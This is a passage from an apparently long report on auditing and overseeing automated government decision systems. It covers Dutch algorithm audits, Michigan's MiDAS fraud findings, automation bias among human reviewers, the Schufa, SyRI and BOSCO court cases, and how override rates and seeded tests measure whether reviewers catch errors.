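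The state phased in its risk management software from the 2007 tax year, so the 5,000 sampled cases reflect work done before it. The auditors studied the software's effect on quality separately. To compare quality before and after its introduction, they would have needed a second sample of the same kind from a later year, and other changes in the tax offices could still have explained part of any difference.

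### Nine algorithms in the Netherlands

Nobody had defined what the Dutch government should require of its algorithms, so in 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit developed a set of basic requirements together with many of the agencies concerned. It then tested nine systems from many areas of government against these requirements. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that three of the nine met them all.

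| What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|
| Links traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Met all requirements |
| Assesses medical fitness to drive | Met all requirements |
| Alerts municipalities to welfare payments that may be irregular | Met all requirements |
| Decides on housing benefit | Inadequate IT controls |
| Assesses state pension applications | Inadequate IT controls |
| Assesses applications for Covid support for businesses | Inadequate IT controls |
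| Judges the quality of passport photographs | Several failings, including no independent way to verify the software |
| Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Several failings, including unclear responsibility for outsourced software |
| Predicts where and when crime is likely | Several failings, including no check for bias |

The requirements covered governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT controls, and ethical principles applied to all four. Auditors answered a list of questions for each system and scored how well the agency controlled its risks. Many of the faults were basic. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The agency responsible for passport photographs had outsourced its software and could not check for itself whether the program judged the photographs correctly. The auditors warned that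 this could lead to discrimination.

According to the Algemene Rekenkamer's full Dutch report, *Algoritmes getoetst*, seven of the nine systems used simple techniques such as decision trees and data matching. The two complex systems, used for passport photographs and crime prediction, only assisted officials. Auditors did not need to understand machine learning to find that an agency no longer knew who could change its data.

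In the Covid support scheme the report describes, software compared each application with other government data, such as tax returns. If it rated the risk low, it approved the application, and the business received the money within five days without an official looking at the case. High-risk applications went to an official, and only an official could refuse them. Officials also manually checked every application from anyone who had misused the scheme before.

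This division of labour is sensible, but it creates the blind spot described above. Officials would find further misuse mostly among people they already suspected, and would miss wrong approvals unless somebody checked a sample of approved cases.

The auditors deliberately chose systems with a large effect on the public and a high risk of improper use. They state that the results therefore allow no general conclusions about the Dutch government as a whole, so the finding that two thirds were deficient applies only to the algorithms they audited. The selection also excluded pilots and systems that agencies had already abandoned.

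A system can also score well on controls and still make many errors, because an agency can document its model, protect its data and assign clear responsibilities even if the system's flags are right 14 per cent of the time. The system that alerts municipalities to irregular welfare payments met every basic requirement in the audit. But in a list of questions about the audit, members of the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of parliament, had to ask how often municipalities followed up the alerts and how often the alerts proved correct.

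This gap matters because so many people are involved. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer that its benefits office uses automated rules to calculate 15.8 billion euros in allowances a year for 5.7 million households. The audit covered the rules for one of these allowances, housing benefit. If a wrong rule affected only one household in 200, that would be 28,500 households, and an auditor who examined a few dozen files could easily miss the error. Under the formula for sample size, only a few thousand cases would be needed for a population of this size.

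The state secretary for digitisation took immediate action after the audit, but the auditors called the reaction of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" (Netherlands Court of Audit, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). They also warned against simply switching algorithms off. The pension agency had stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, which left staff with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse. A fair audit would compare the software's errors with those officials make without it, which requires a sample of manual decisions too.

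Two years later, for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which artificial intelligence systems they were using or had used. The organisations listed 433, of which 167 were still experiments. For more than half of the systems, they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks, and often they did not know whether a system worked as intended. The auditors also saw an incentive for organisations to classify their systems as low risk.

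This survey covered far more systems than the 2022 audit but examined each far less closely. It relied on what the organisations reported, so it would miss any system that its owner had forgotten or did not regard as artificial intelligence. It could show that an agency had no measurements but could not provide them.

Detailed audits continue on a small scale. In February 2025 the government told parliament that the auditors would examine three algorithms in that year's accountability audit, as in previous years (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). The organisations concerned already knew they were on the list. Three a year is very few beside 433 systems, even if the auditors choose the riskiest. The agencies will have to do most of the measurement themselves, with outside auditors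 checking whether they do it properly.

### Reviewing every accusation in Michigan

Michigan eventually reviewed its fraud findings case by case instead of sampling them, and found that 93 per cent were wrong. The state also recorded the reasons for the errors. A count alone would have shown that MiDAS was failing, but not that its averaging of wages needed repair.

An error rate this high would have been easy to detect early. If 93 per cent of findings are wrong, an auditor who picks ten at random has a 97 per cent chance of drawing at least eight wrong ones. Someone who knew how to assess an unemployment claim could have checked ten files in a few days during the program's first month, but the people accused waited years for a settlement.

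The review covered only people whom the state had accused of fraud, so it could measure how many accusations were false but not how many fraudulent claims MiDAS had missed. It therefore could not establish whether the program was any good at detecting fraud, which was why the state had introduced it. Any check of flagged cases has this limitation.

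## Whether officials who check the output catch its errors

An audit usually finds errors after the decisions have taken effect. To stop errors sooner, many laws require a human reviewer, an official who checks individual outputs and can change them. The cases so far give little reason for confidence that reviewers catch errors. Staff had taken part in some of the fraud findings that Michigan later reversed, and HMRC officials made every child benefit suspension by hand.

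### What the law asks of reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 laws, bills, guidelines and similar documents from around the world. Twenty restrict or set conditions on decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

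Article 22 of the GDPR, the best-known restriction on solely automated decisions, covers those with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It forbids them unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must at least be able to have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

This protection has limits. People have to ask for a reviewer after the decision has harmed them, and Green points out that many lack the knowledge or means to do so. An agency can also try to avoid the article by having an official approve each result.

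Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. This includes understanding a system's limits, staying aware that they may rely on it too much, and being able to reverse its output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the maker must also document how accurate the system should be, so reviewers seem to be responsible for checking it against that figure. But for many tasks nobody knows the correct answer, or views of what is correct change over time. This makes it hard to prove that a reviewer relied too much on the system, and expert testimony appears to be the only workable proof for now.

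### When a score is already the decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has made Article 22 harder to avoid. In the Schufa case, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from Schufa, a credit agency. She asked Schufa to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. Schufa told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It added that its clients, not Schufa, made the decisions.

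The CJEU (2023) rejected this defence. It held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. Schufa's software produced the score automatically, and according to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU therefore concluded that the score was itself an automated decision, provided that lenders "draw strongly" on it.

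The court was also concerned that treating only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. Schufa would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how Schufa had calculated it. The ruling still allows scoring under the exceptions in Article 22, and it left the German court to examine whether national law provided a valid one.

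The safeguards therefore still apply when a clerk signs the refusal. A public office that receives scores from another body and nearly always follows them is in much the same position as the bank. The ruling is less clear about an agency that calculates scores for its own staff, because the court's reasoning about the gap depended on there being three separate parties. In either case, a record of how often officials depart from the score would help a claimant show how strongly those officials rely on it.

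### Five false matches in six

The CJEU has directly required human review of automated checks on air passengers. Its *Opinion 1/15* (2017) concerned a draft agreement under which airlines would send booking records to Canada, and software would compare them with databases and risk criteria before each landing. In one year, 28 million people had flown between the EU and Canada, and analysis of their records had helped the authorities arrest 178, or about one in 157,000. With a base rate this low, most matches would probably be false.

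The court observed that some matches were bound to be wrong because the software would use unverified data and criteria set in advance. It held that an official must re-examine each match individually before the authorities take any measure against the passenger, and that the measure may not rest "solely and decisively" on the automated result.

In June 2022, in case C-817/19, the CJEU applied similar reasoning to the EU's own passenger records directive. Officials who reviewed the automated matches in 2018 and 2019 had found that at least five out of six people flagged were wrongly identified. The court still accepted the system, but said its suitability essentially depended on this review working properly.

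The court therefore required member states to give reviewers clear and objective criteria for deciding whether a match justifies suspicion and whether the processing discriminates. The reviewing unit must document its checks and may not pass on a match that gives no reasonable grounds for suspicion. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion. The court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review, because a reviewer might be unable to find out why the program picked someone.

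The digital rights network EDRi drew a different conclusion from the same figure, arguing in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* that five wrong matches in six should be ample evidence that the analysis is unsuitable, with or without a manual check.

The reviewers rejected most of the matches they received, so they were not just approving everything. But the figure counts only the false matches they noticed. It doesn't show how many they missed, or how many real suspects they dismissed. The court listed duties for how officials carry out the review, but none of these requires testing how often the officials are right.

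### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green argues that policies relying on officials to catch a system's errors assume an ability that people mostly lack. Researchers have long documented automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system instead of checking independently. People overlook a problem because the system gave no warning, or they follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Training reduces this tendency but does not eliminate it.

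The researcher Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 that checking a machine's work is hard because an organisation automates a job when the machine does it better than the staff, then asks the same staff to judge whether the machine is doing it well.

Reviewers who override the software often make decisions worse, although many policies treat their freedom to do so as the main safeguard. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

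Green's second argument is that the promise of human review makes bad systems acceptable. An agency that does not trust software to work without frequent corrections should improve it or stop using it, but having a reviewer gives the agency an excuse to do neither. He criticises the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling in *State v. Loomis* on similar grounds. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing because judges keep their discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed it without the score. But a score that may never change a sentence cannot improve sentencing, so there is no reason to use it.

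Review also shifts blame from the leaders who choose a system to the officials below them. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

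Reviewers can be useful without being reliable, so Green's first argument proves less than it may seem to. In the invented benefits agency, the software flagged 49,500 honest people and 8,000 fraudsters. If reviewers cleared nine in ten of the honest people and none of the fraudsters, 4,950 false accusations would remain, and the share of accusations that were false would fall from 86 to 38 per cent. That would be a large improvement, even though the software would be no better. Green's second argument still applies, because an agency that expected reviewers to be this good might buy software it would otherwise have rejected.

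Green would still allow human review, but he wants agencies to justify a system in writing before they adopt it. They would have to show that the software is trustworthy and that the decision is suitable for it. The more individual judgement a decision requires, the less likely it is to be suitable. If the plan includes human review, the agency would also need evidence that people can do the reviewing and that it improves decisions. Researchers could test this cheaply with laypeople first, then with the officials who would use the system. The public or an elected body would have to approve the written justification, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology before city departments may use it.

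This would reverse the usual burden of proof, and no policy Green surveyed required such a test. A laboratory cannot easily reproduce a heavy caseload or a manager who dislikes delays, so Green also wants agencies to monitor reviewers after launch, for instance by checking whether they override the software more often for one racial group than another.

### What experiments and practice show

Some of the clearest experiments come from medicine, where researchers can compare a reviewer's answer with a known diagnosis or an agreed treatment. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes one in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In this 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with the help of AI suggestions. When a suggestion was wrong, even experienced radiologists became significantly less accurate.

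In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short texts. Their choices became significantly worse when they received a wrong recommendation with a brief, easily understood explanation. An explanation meant to help the reviewer can therefore make a wrong answer more convincing.

Both experiments show how bad advice affects trained people, but they do not establish that using software makes people's decisions worse overall, since good advice may help them in the remaining cases.

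A 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined whether reviewers stop discrimination. In experiments on hiring and lending, some of the 1,400 professionals received recommendations from an AI system and others did not. One system was designed to reduce bias and another was not. Reviewers who filtered out discrimination should have followed the fair system more often than the unfair one, but the study found no such tendency, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor. Participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests.

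The participants worked in recruitment and lending, not as officials deciding on benefits. A public office has no profits to protect, though it may have savings targets with a similar effect. The result suggests that whoever chooses the software has more influence on discrimination than whoever reviews its output.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Staff there decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, with the help of a score that predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The study examined what staff did when the score was wrong. Green, who has reason to play the result down, acknowledges that they overrode many of the errors.

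London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were, according to research that Green cites.

### Why the results differ

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews earlier research that explains part of the difference. Complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely more on the software, while having to answer to others for a decision makes them rely on it less. Some people show algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, and ignore correct advice. Which tendency is stronger depends partly on the type of task and on how much of it the software performs.

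Whether reviewers catch errors probably depends most on what they know apart from the output. In Allegheny County, staff have the report about the child, so they can notice a score that does not fit it. A police officer in the street has two images of a face and perhaps a few seconds before the person walks away. Officials who check passenger records can often compare a traveller's details with the database entry that produced the match, which may be why they rejected so many matches.

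The American judges had plenty of information and full authority, yet their overrides still did harm, plausibly because a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may end up in the newspapers, while nobody can identify a detained person who would have stayed out of trouble. Accountability may protect judges from automation bias but also make them too severe.

Discrimination is hard to catch partly because a biased recommendation about one applicant looks like any other, and the bias becomes visible only across many files. Reviewers who have the documents can reasonably be expected to catch a wrong income figure or a mistaken identity. It is much less reasonable to expect them to notice that a model underrates women, which is a task for auditors who can compare groups. Reviewers also won't usually catch fraud that the software missed, because those files never reach them.

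### What reviewers need

The European Data Protection Supervisor adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers must have a practical way to intervene, the information to judge the output, the authority to override it, and intentions that fit the task. Most of these conditions depend on the agency.

From 2014 to 2019, software in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the formal power to change a person's category, but they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. The software also presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared questions from their superiors.

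Time is the easiest condition to check. If the invented benefits agency spent half an hour on each of its 57,500 flagged claimants, the review would take 28,750 hours, about a year's work for 16 officials. At two minutes a file, one official could do most of it in a year, but would barely have time to open the documents. An agency that has bought software to save on staff will be tempted by the shorter review, so an overseer should ask how many files a reviewer handles per day.

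Reviewers also need information that does not come from the software. When HMRC moved its payroll check to the end of the process, it took away the record most likely to show that a parent still lived in Britain. Explanations of the software's output are a poor substitute for such information. The EDPS cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance on the output when tasks were difficult, the explanations were simple and participants had an incentive to be right. Other research found that explanations increased over-reliance.

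Officials are less likely to use their authority to override software if doing so is risky for them. An official who wrongly overrides the software has to answer for the mistake, while one who wrongly agrees with it can blame the software. Some agencies make this imbalance worse by requiring a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. There are good reasons to record why an official disagreed, but these requirements make agreeing the quickest way to get through cases. An agency could reduce the imbalance by also requiring reasons for a random sample of decisions that agree with the software.

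Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the software's. Green and the EDPS both recommend this, and it has improved results in experiments, but it takes longer and suits only decisions that can wait. Showing trainees real examples of the system's failures also reduces automation bias. For serious decisions, two officials can assess the same file without knowing each other's answer. This makes the second assessment more independent than having the second official confirm the first's answer, but it roughly doubles the work.

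### How to read an override rate

The simplest statistic about reviewers is the override rate, the share of outputs they change. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. This could mean that officers trust the software too much, or that they examine every case carefully and the software is right 95 per cent of the time.

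Two invented offices show how misleading the rate can be. Each reviews 10,000 outputs, and neither changes a correct one.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch | 80 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Outputs changed | 80 | 80 |
| Override rate | 0.8 per cent | 0.8 per cent |
| Errors that remain | 20 | 920 |

Office A has good software and attentive reviewers, while Office B has poor software and reviewers who catch almost nothing. Reviewers in both offices override the software at the same rate, but 46 times as many errors remain in Office B.

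The general formula is:

r = e × c + (1 − e) × w

Here r is the override rate, e is the software's error rate, c is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, and w is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. An agency that knows only r cannot calculate e, c or w.

A high override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose software makes 500 errors in 10,000 outputs and reviewers change 2,000 outputs, a rate of 20 per cent. If they correct 300 of the errors but wrongly change 1,700 correct results, the office ends up with 1,900 errors, almost four times as many as the software made. Under some guidance, including that of Britain's data protection authority, a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the software too often. A manager could meet that test by telling staff to disagree more, which would not make them more accurate.

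To tell the two offices apart, the agency has to give reviewers cases with a known answer. In a seeded test, it mixes invented files containing a wrong output into the normal work and counts how many the reviewers catch. If it plants 100 such files, Office A should catch about 80 and Office B about 8. The formula for sample size gives a margin of about eight percentage points either way for Office A, so chance would not hide the difference between the offices.

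The result also helps the agency estimate the software's error rate. If reviewers never change correct outputs, the error rate is the override rate divided by the share of errors they catch. For Office A, this is 0.8 per cent / 0.8, or 1 per cent. For Office B, it is 0.8 per cent / 0.08, or 10 per cent. The agency can also plant files with correct outputs to find out whether reviewers wrongly change them.

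Security staff who screen luggage by X-ray are already tested with a technique called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons and other threats at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends the technique partly because people become less attentive when errors are rare, and the planted items keep them alert. The test may therefore overstate how well reviewers would perform in an office that plants nothing.

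The planted files must look real, or staff will recognise them, and the agency has to remove them before they trigger a payment or an investigation. The files reveal only the kinds of error the testers thought of. Like random samples, they work much better for errors of fact than for errors in predictions.

HMRC could have planted a fictitious parent's file, with payroll records showing a job in Britain. Without a check of payroll records at the start, even the most careful official would probably have suspended the parent's child benefit. The test would have exposed the missing check in the first week.

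## What outsiders can see and check

Applicants, journalists, researchers and judges mostly cannot open an agency's files the way auditors and reviewers can, so they depend on what the agency discloses. They can still do part of the oversight, and how much depends on the kind of information they have.

| What outsiders get | What they can do with it | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that software assessed a person | Ask questions, complain or appeal | Why the software reached its result |
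| A public register of systems | See which agencies use software, and for what | Whether the systems work, or which ones are missing |
| An explanation of one's own case | Correct wrong data or dispute a wrong rule | How the system treats everyone else |
| Access to code, model or data | Compare the program with the law, or test it | How often real decisions are wrong, unless they also have the facts of those cases |

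### Notice and registers

The Dutch government's SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) gave people almost no notice. It linked records from municipalities, the tax authority, benefits agencies and other bodies to find people who might be committing fraud. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the ministry had to announce each project in the Government Gazette, but nobody had to tell residents that SyRI had processed their data or produced a risk report on them. The ministry could keep these reports for up to two years. People could ask whether they were in the register of risk reports, but few would think to ask. One Rotterdam project used a model letter to residents, though no law required it.

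Sometimes even the staff do not know about an automated system. Civio, a non-profit in Madrid that investigates public bodies, describes one case in its *Management Report 2025*, a facial recognition system for about 170,000 patients in Ceuta and Melilla, two Spanish cities in North Africa. Civio found that nobody had informed the health professionals about the system, so they could not tell their patients.

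A public register helps people who have not yet dealt with a system. Britain and the Netherlands have national registers in which public bodies describe their algorithms, and Civio is campaigning for a compulsory one in Spain. The number of entries is a poor measure of how complete a register is, because there is rarely a full list to compare it with. Researchers have compiled their own lists. Gontarz (2023), in *Judicial Review of Automated Administrative Decision-making*, cites a list of over 150 systems in Germany and another of 829 algorithms in the US federal government. Both figures date from 2022 or earlier, and the lists count different things, so they do not show which country automates more.

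An outsider can estimate how complete a register is by compiling a second, independent list, for instance from public contracts. If journalists find 50 systems this way and only 10 are in the register, the register probably contains about a fifth of the systems that agencies buy. Programs written by an agency's own staff have no contract, so they may be missing from both lists. The Dutch auditors' 2024 survey of AI systems could also serve as a second list, though, like the register, it relied on what agencies reported.

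Entries also go out of date. When Civio asked how the Spanish police were using VeriPol, their best-known AI program, it learned that the police had stopped using it in October 2024 because its results had no legal validity.

### A risk model the court could not check

Several civil society groups and two authors sued the Dutch State over SyRI, and a trade union federation joined them. In court, the State outlined how the risk model worked. The model gave a person points for each risk indicator that applied, with more points for rarer indicators, and flagged anyone who reached a preset threshold as a potential hit. Staff at the labour inspectorate then examined the hits and removed false ones before the ministry issued risk reports.

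The State gave a few examples of indicators, such as a person having several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registering several vehicles within a short time. It kept the actual indicators and the data used in each project secret because people might adjust their behaviour. The law allowed 17 categories of data, and the judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside them.

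The claimants described SyRI as an untargeted search that used self-learning software on masses of data. The State said SyRI compared existing records using a simple decision tree. The court said it could not assess whether the State's account was correct, because the State had given it neither the model nor any other objectively verifiable information. It accepted ministers' statements to parliament that SyRI did not currently use deep learning, but noted that the law would allow it.

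On 5 February 2020 the Hague District Court held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life and had no binding effect. The court found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report when they could not find out what had led to it. People without a risk report could not know whether the State had processed their data properly.

The court was also concerned about discrimination. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the model might have linked risk to poverty or an immigrant background without anyone intending it. Outsiders could not tell whether the government had dealt with this danger. The inspectorate's manual check did not reassure the judges, because how staff made the final selection was also secret.

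No independent body examined beforehand whether a project needed all the data it combined. Each agency judged whether its own data was needed. A steering group gave non-binding advice, but its members were organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The data protection authority had only a general supervisory role afterwards.

The State lost the SyRI case because nobody could check its assurances. The judges did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone or that its risk reports were wrong. They accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify a system of this kind, and they did not require proof that it worked. The model could have been as harmless as the State claimed, but only the State had the evidence, and it had chosen not to produce it.

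The court objected to the lack of insight into SyRI "without further legal safeguards to compensate", but the ruling does not require governments to publish every risk model. A secret model might therefore be lawful if an independent body could examine it thoroughly, although the judges did not say how thorough the examination must be.

### An explanation of one's own case

Under the GDPR, people subject to a solely automated decision can ask for meaningful information about its logic and its consequences for them. The case of a Spanish discount on electricity bills shows the effects of not receiving this information.

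Since 2017, Spanish electricity suppliers have entered applicants' details into BOSCO, a government program that checks whether they qualify as vulnerable consumers. BOSCO returns a green or red flag, which the supplier must follow. It gives no reason unless the check itself fails. In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), its judgment on the program, the Spanish Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) accepted that there may be good grounds for not telling suppliers the reason, since they don't need to know such things as a customer's income. But applicants had no other way to learn the reason, so if they complained to the consumer authorities, they had to do so without knowing what had gone wrong.

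FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), an article by a European free software association, describes a widowed pensioner whom BOSCO rejected when she applied for a discount on the basis of her income. Widowed pensioners like her were entitled to the discount even if their income was over the limit. If the refusal had said "income too high", she or an adviser could have pointed this out. An applicant knows her own circumstances better than any auditor does, so even a one-line explanation can expose a mistake.

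AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* puts the discount at 85 euros a year for someone earning less than 940 euros a month, and 137 euros for someone earning less than 470. Hardly anyone would go to court over so small a sum, although it matters to a poor household.

Explanations can also mislead because the agency writes them and may describe the rule it meant to apply instead of the one its program applies. If the ministry had explained BOSCO by quoting the regulation, it would have stated the law correctly but misdescribed the program. Someone has to examine what the program does to find such an error.

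### The Spanish ruling on source code

Rejected applicants contacted Civio, which in 2018 asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical documents and source code, the instructions that programmers write. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release the specification and test results, but not the code. According to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, the organisation revealed that year that the program contained significant errors. Civio told the courts that BOSCO wrongly refused widows and required from large families a form of consent that the rules did not mention.

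Civio found errors without seeing the code. It wanted the code so it could check for others, but two courts refused. They accepted the State's arguments that the code was its intellectual property and that publishing it would help hackers reach tax records and data on disabled people and victims of domestic violence.

The Supreme Court overturned these decisions on 11 September 2025 and ordered the State to give Civio the code. It agreed that copyright protected the program, but held that this did not by itself justify withholding the code. Copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment. This purpose mattered much less for BOSCO, because a public authority had written it to carry out a public task and was not competing with anyone. The State could also limit misuse by making Civio sign a confidentiality agreement or forbidding it to pass the code on.

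The Tribunal Supremo had to accept the lower courts' finding that disclosing BOSCO's code increased the risk of an attack. But the government's experts had said this was true of any computer program, and if such a general risk were enough, no agency would have to disclose code. The lower courts had not weighed the risk against the public interest in access, which the transparency law requires. The Tribunal Supremo added that outside scrutiny can reveal weaknesses early, and that Spain had published the code of its Covid-19 contact-tracing app. BOSCO's code contained no applicants' data.

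The judges supported disclosing BOSCO's code partly because the program decided whether poor households got help, gave no reasons and would repeat any error automatically. They also noted that no independent supervisory authority ensured that such programs worked correctly. They considered a description of BOSCO's functions insufficient because only the code would show exactly whether the program followed the regulations.

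The remark about supervision is open to some dispute, because Spain's data protection authority had classified BOSCO as an automated individual decision in November 2024. But the judges were apparently thinking of checking whether the program applies electricity law correctly, which is different from classifying it.

Under the ruling, transparency may sometimes require Spanish agencies to give access to their code, but they do not have to publish all their software. Courts must weigh the interests in each case, and could reach a different result for a police program bought from a private company.

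Civio won the case but was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025. It also counted 324 transparency rulings that central government bodies had not complied with between 2015 and March 2025, and 942 at regional and local level. These figures show that BOSCO was not an isolated case, but they do not show how common non-compliance is without the total number of rulings. Vink (2026), in *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, reported in August that Civio was preparing requests for other algorithms, including some used in social security and employment services, and was documenting how agencies resist the precedent.

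Other European countries differ on whether outsiders can see the code of government software. In Sweden, a journalist asked for the code of software that handles welfare applications in the municipality of Trelleborg. The municipality called it a trade secret, but an administrative court of appeal held that it was a public document (Biber 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*). A French law of 2016 treats source code as a government document that agencies must release in certain circumstances, but according to FSFE, French courts have blocked access in some cases. In the Netherlands, a volunteer failed to obtain the code of an app that merely shows parliamentary debates.

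### Gaming, security and suppliers' property

The best argument for secrecy is that people who know the criteria will game them, but its strength depends on what the software does. BOSCO was supposed to apply published rules, so an applicant who read the code would learn only what the regulation already said, or that the program departed from it. A fraud model is different because it relies on signs of fraud, which people can hide without stopping the fraud. Someone who knew that SyRI counted lock-up garages, for example, could register the next one in a relative's name.

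Secrecy also hides criteria that people cannot easily game. Polish job centres kept secret their software for sorting unemployed people and the questionnaire it relied on, because they feared people would learn which answers to give. Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, eventually obtained the questions through a freedom of information request and published them. According to research that Gontarz cites, having a disability or being a single mother was in some cases enough to put a person in the category that received the least help. A single mother cannot easily change her status to improve her score, but she has a strong interest in knowing that it counts against her.

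An agency can often publish the types of data it uses, its reasons for using them and its test results, while withholding the exact thresholds that would help people game the system. Random inspections, which German tax law requires, also make gaming less rewarding, because a person who avoids every risk indicator may still be inspected.

The security argument is stronger when an agency can point to a specific weakness that it cannot quickly repair. It could then delay disclosure or withhold the sensitive part. Spain's transparency law allows partial access, and Civio had offered to accept only the code that made the decision.

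Disclosure is a harder problem when a supplier owns the program than it was in the Spanish case, where the State owned BOSCO. A company that sells the same program to twenty cities has a commercial interest in keeping competitors from copying it. The Slovak court nevertheless refused to let agencies withhold information by citing suppliers' trade secrets. The practical way to resolve the conflict is for agencies to demand inspection rights in the contract before they sign, while the supplier still wants the sale.

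All three objections are weaker if only a judge or an auditor sees the material. Fraudsters and competitors learn nothing from a sealed file, and the overseers' access rights described earlier exist to allow this kind of confidential review. Gontarz would give the main role to expert public bodies with access to all the documentation, since few members of the public can evaluate a program even if they obtain it.

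Under sealed disclosure, however, the person affected cannot answer evidence she has not seen, and a judge without technical training may miss a fault that her expert would have noticed. One remedy is to let the claimant's expert read the file under a duty of confidentiality, much as the Spanish court proposed for Civio. Sealed disclosure is also useless if the overseer never opens the file.

### Why published code does not reveal error rates

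Code shows what a program does with the data it receives, but not whether the data are accurate. Suppose two offices use the same published program to decide 100,000 applications each. Outdated income records lead to 1,000 wrong decisions (1 per cent) in the first office and 8,000 (8 per cent) in the second, although the code may follow the law perfectly.

Even when a mistake in the code is obvious, outsiders cannot tell from the code how many people it affects. A programmer could see that BOSCO had no exception for widowed pensioners, but would need the applications to count how many of them it had refused. Outsiders have sometimes tried to judge the program by its overall results, but these do not give an error rate. According to Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019), only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries received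 the discount. Civio also blames the complicated procedure for this shortfall, and AlgorithmWatch notes that some people may never have heard of the discount. More than half a million applicants were refused, but nobody has published how many of those refusals were wrong.

Test results can mislead too. The tests that the Spanish ministry had to release compared BOSCO with its specification. If a specification leaves out a group that the law includes, the program can pass every test and still refuse everyone in that group.

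With machine learning, the code may reveal even less. It can consist of general instructions for training and running a model, while the model's behaviour depends on numbers it has learned from past cases. Outsiders then also need the trained model and a set of realistic cases to test it on. Civio reports that one skin cancer program misses one melanoma in three and mistakes one benign mole in five for cancer. Calculating such error rates requires comparing the program's answers with the patients' actual diagnoses.

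Reading code has the advantage over sampling that it can reveal rare faults. If a faulty rule affects one applicant in 10,000, a random sample of 1,825 decisions has only about a 17 per cent chance of including an affected case. A programmer who compares the code with the regulation line by line could find the fault before it harms anyone. But the programmer also has to know that the agency is running the version it disclosed, which an outsider usually cannot confirm.

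Outsiders need error statistics as well as code, and agencies can publish those statistics without revealing personal data or thresholds. Since 1993, for example, Spanish prisons have used a table of risk variables to help decide which prisoners may go on temporary leave. Civio examined 250 court decisions and built a simulator that lets anyone see how the table works. To check whether the table predicts correctly, outsiders would also need to know how many prisoners with each score returned from leave.

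## Money and expert staff for oversight

Overseers need money to pay skilled people to read source code, re-decide sampled cases and inspect an agency's files. The Slovak court named financial resources as a condition of good oversight but did not say how much is enough. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) had been more specific eighteen months earlier, in a case about foreign intelligence. Its *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) describes what kind of staff an overseer needs and roughly how many.

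### What the German court demanded

Reporters Without Borders and seven individuals challenged the powers of the Federal Intelligence Service (BND) to intercept communications between foreigners abroad. The BND does not have to tell them about the surveillance, so those affected rarely get to court. The judges held that the state may use such powers only if independent oversight makes up for the missing legal protection, so they made unusually strict and detailed demands.

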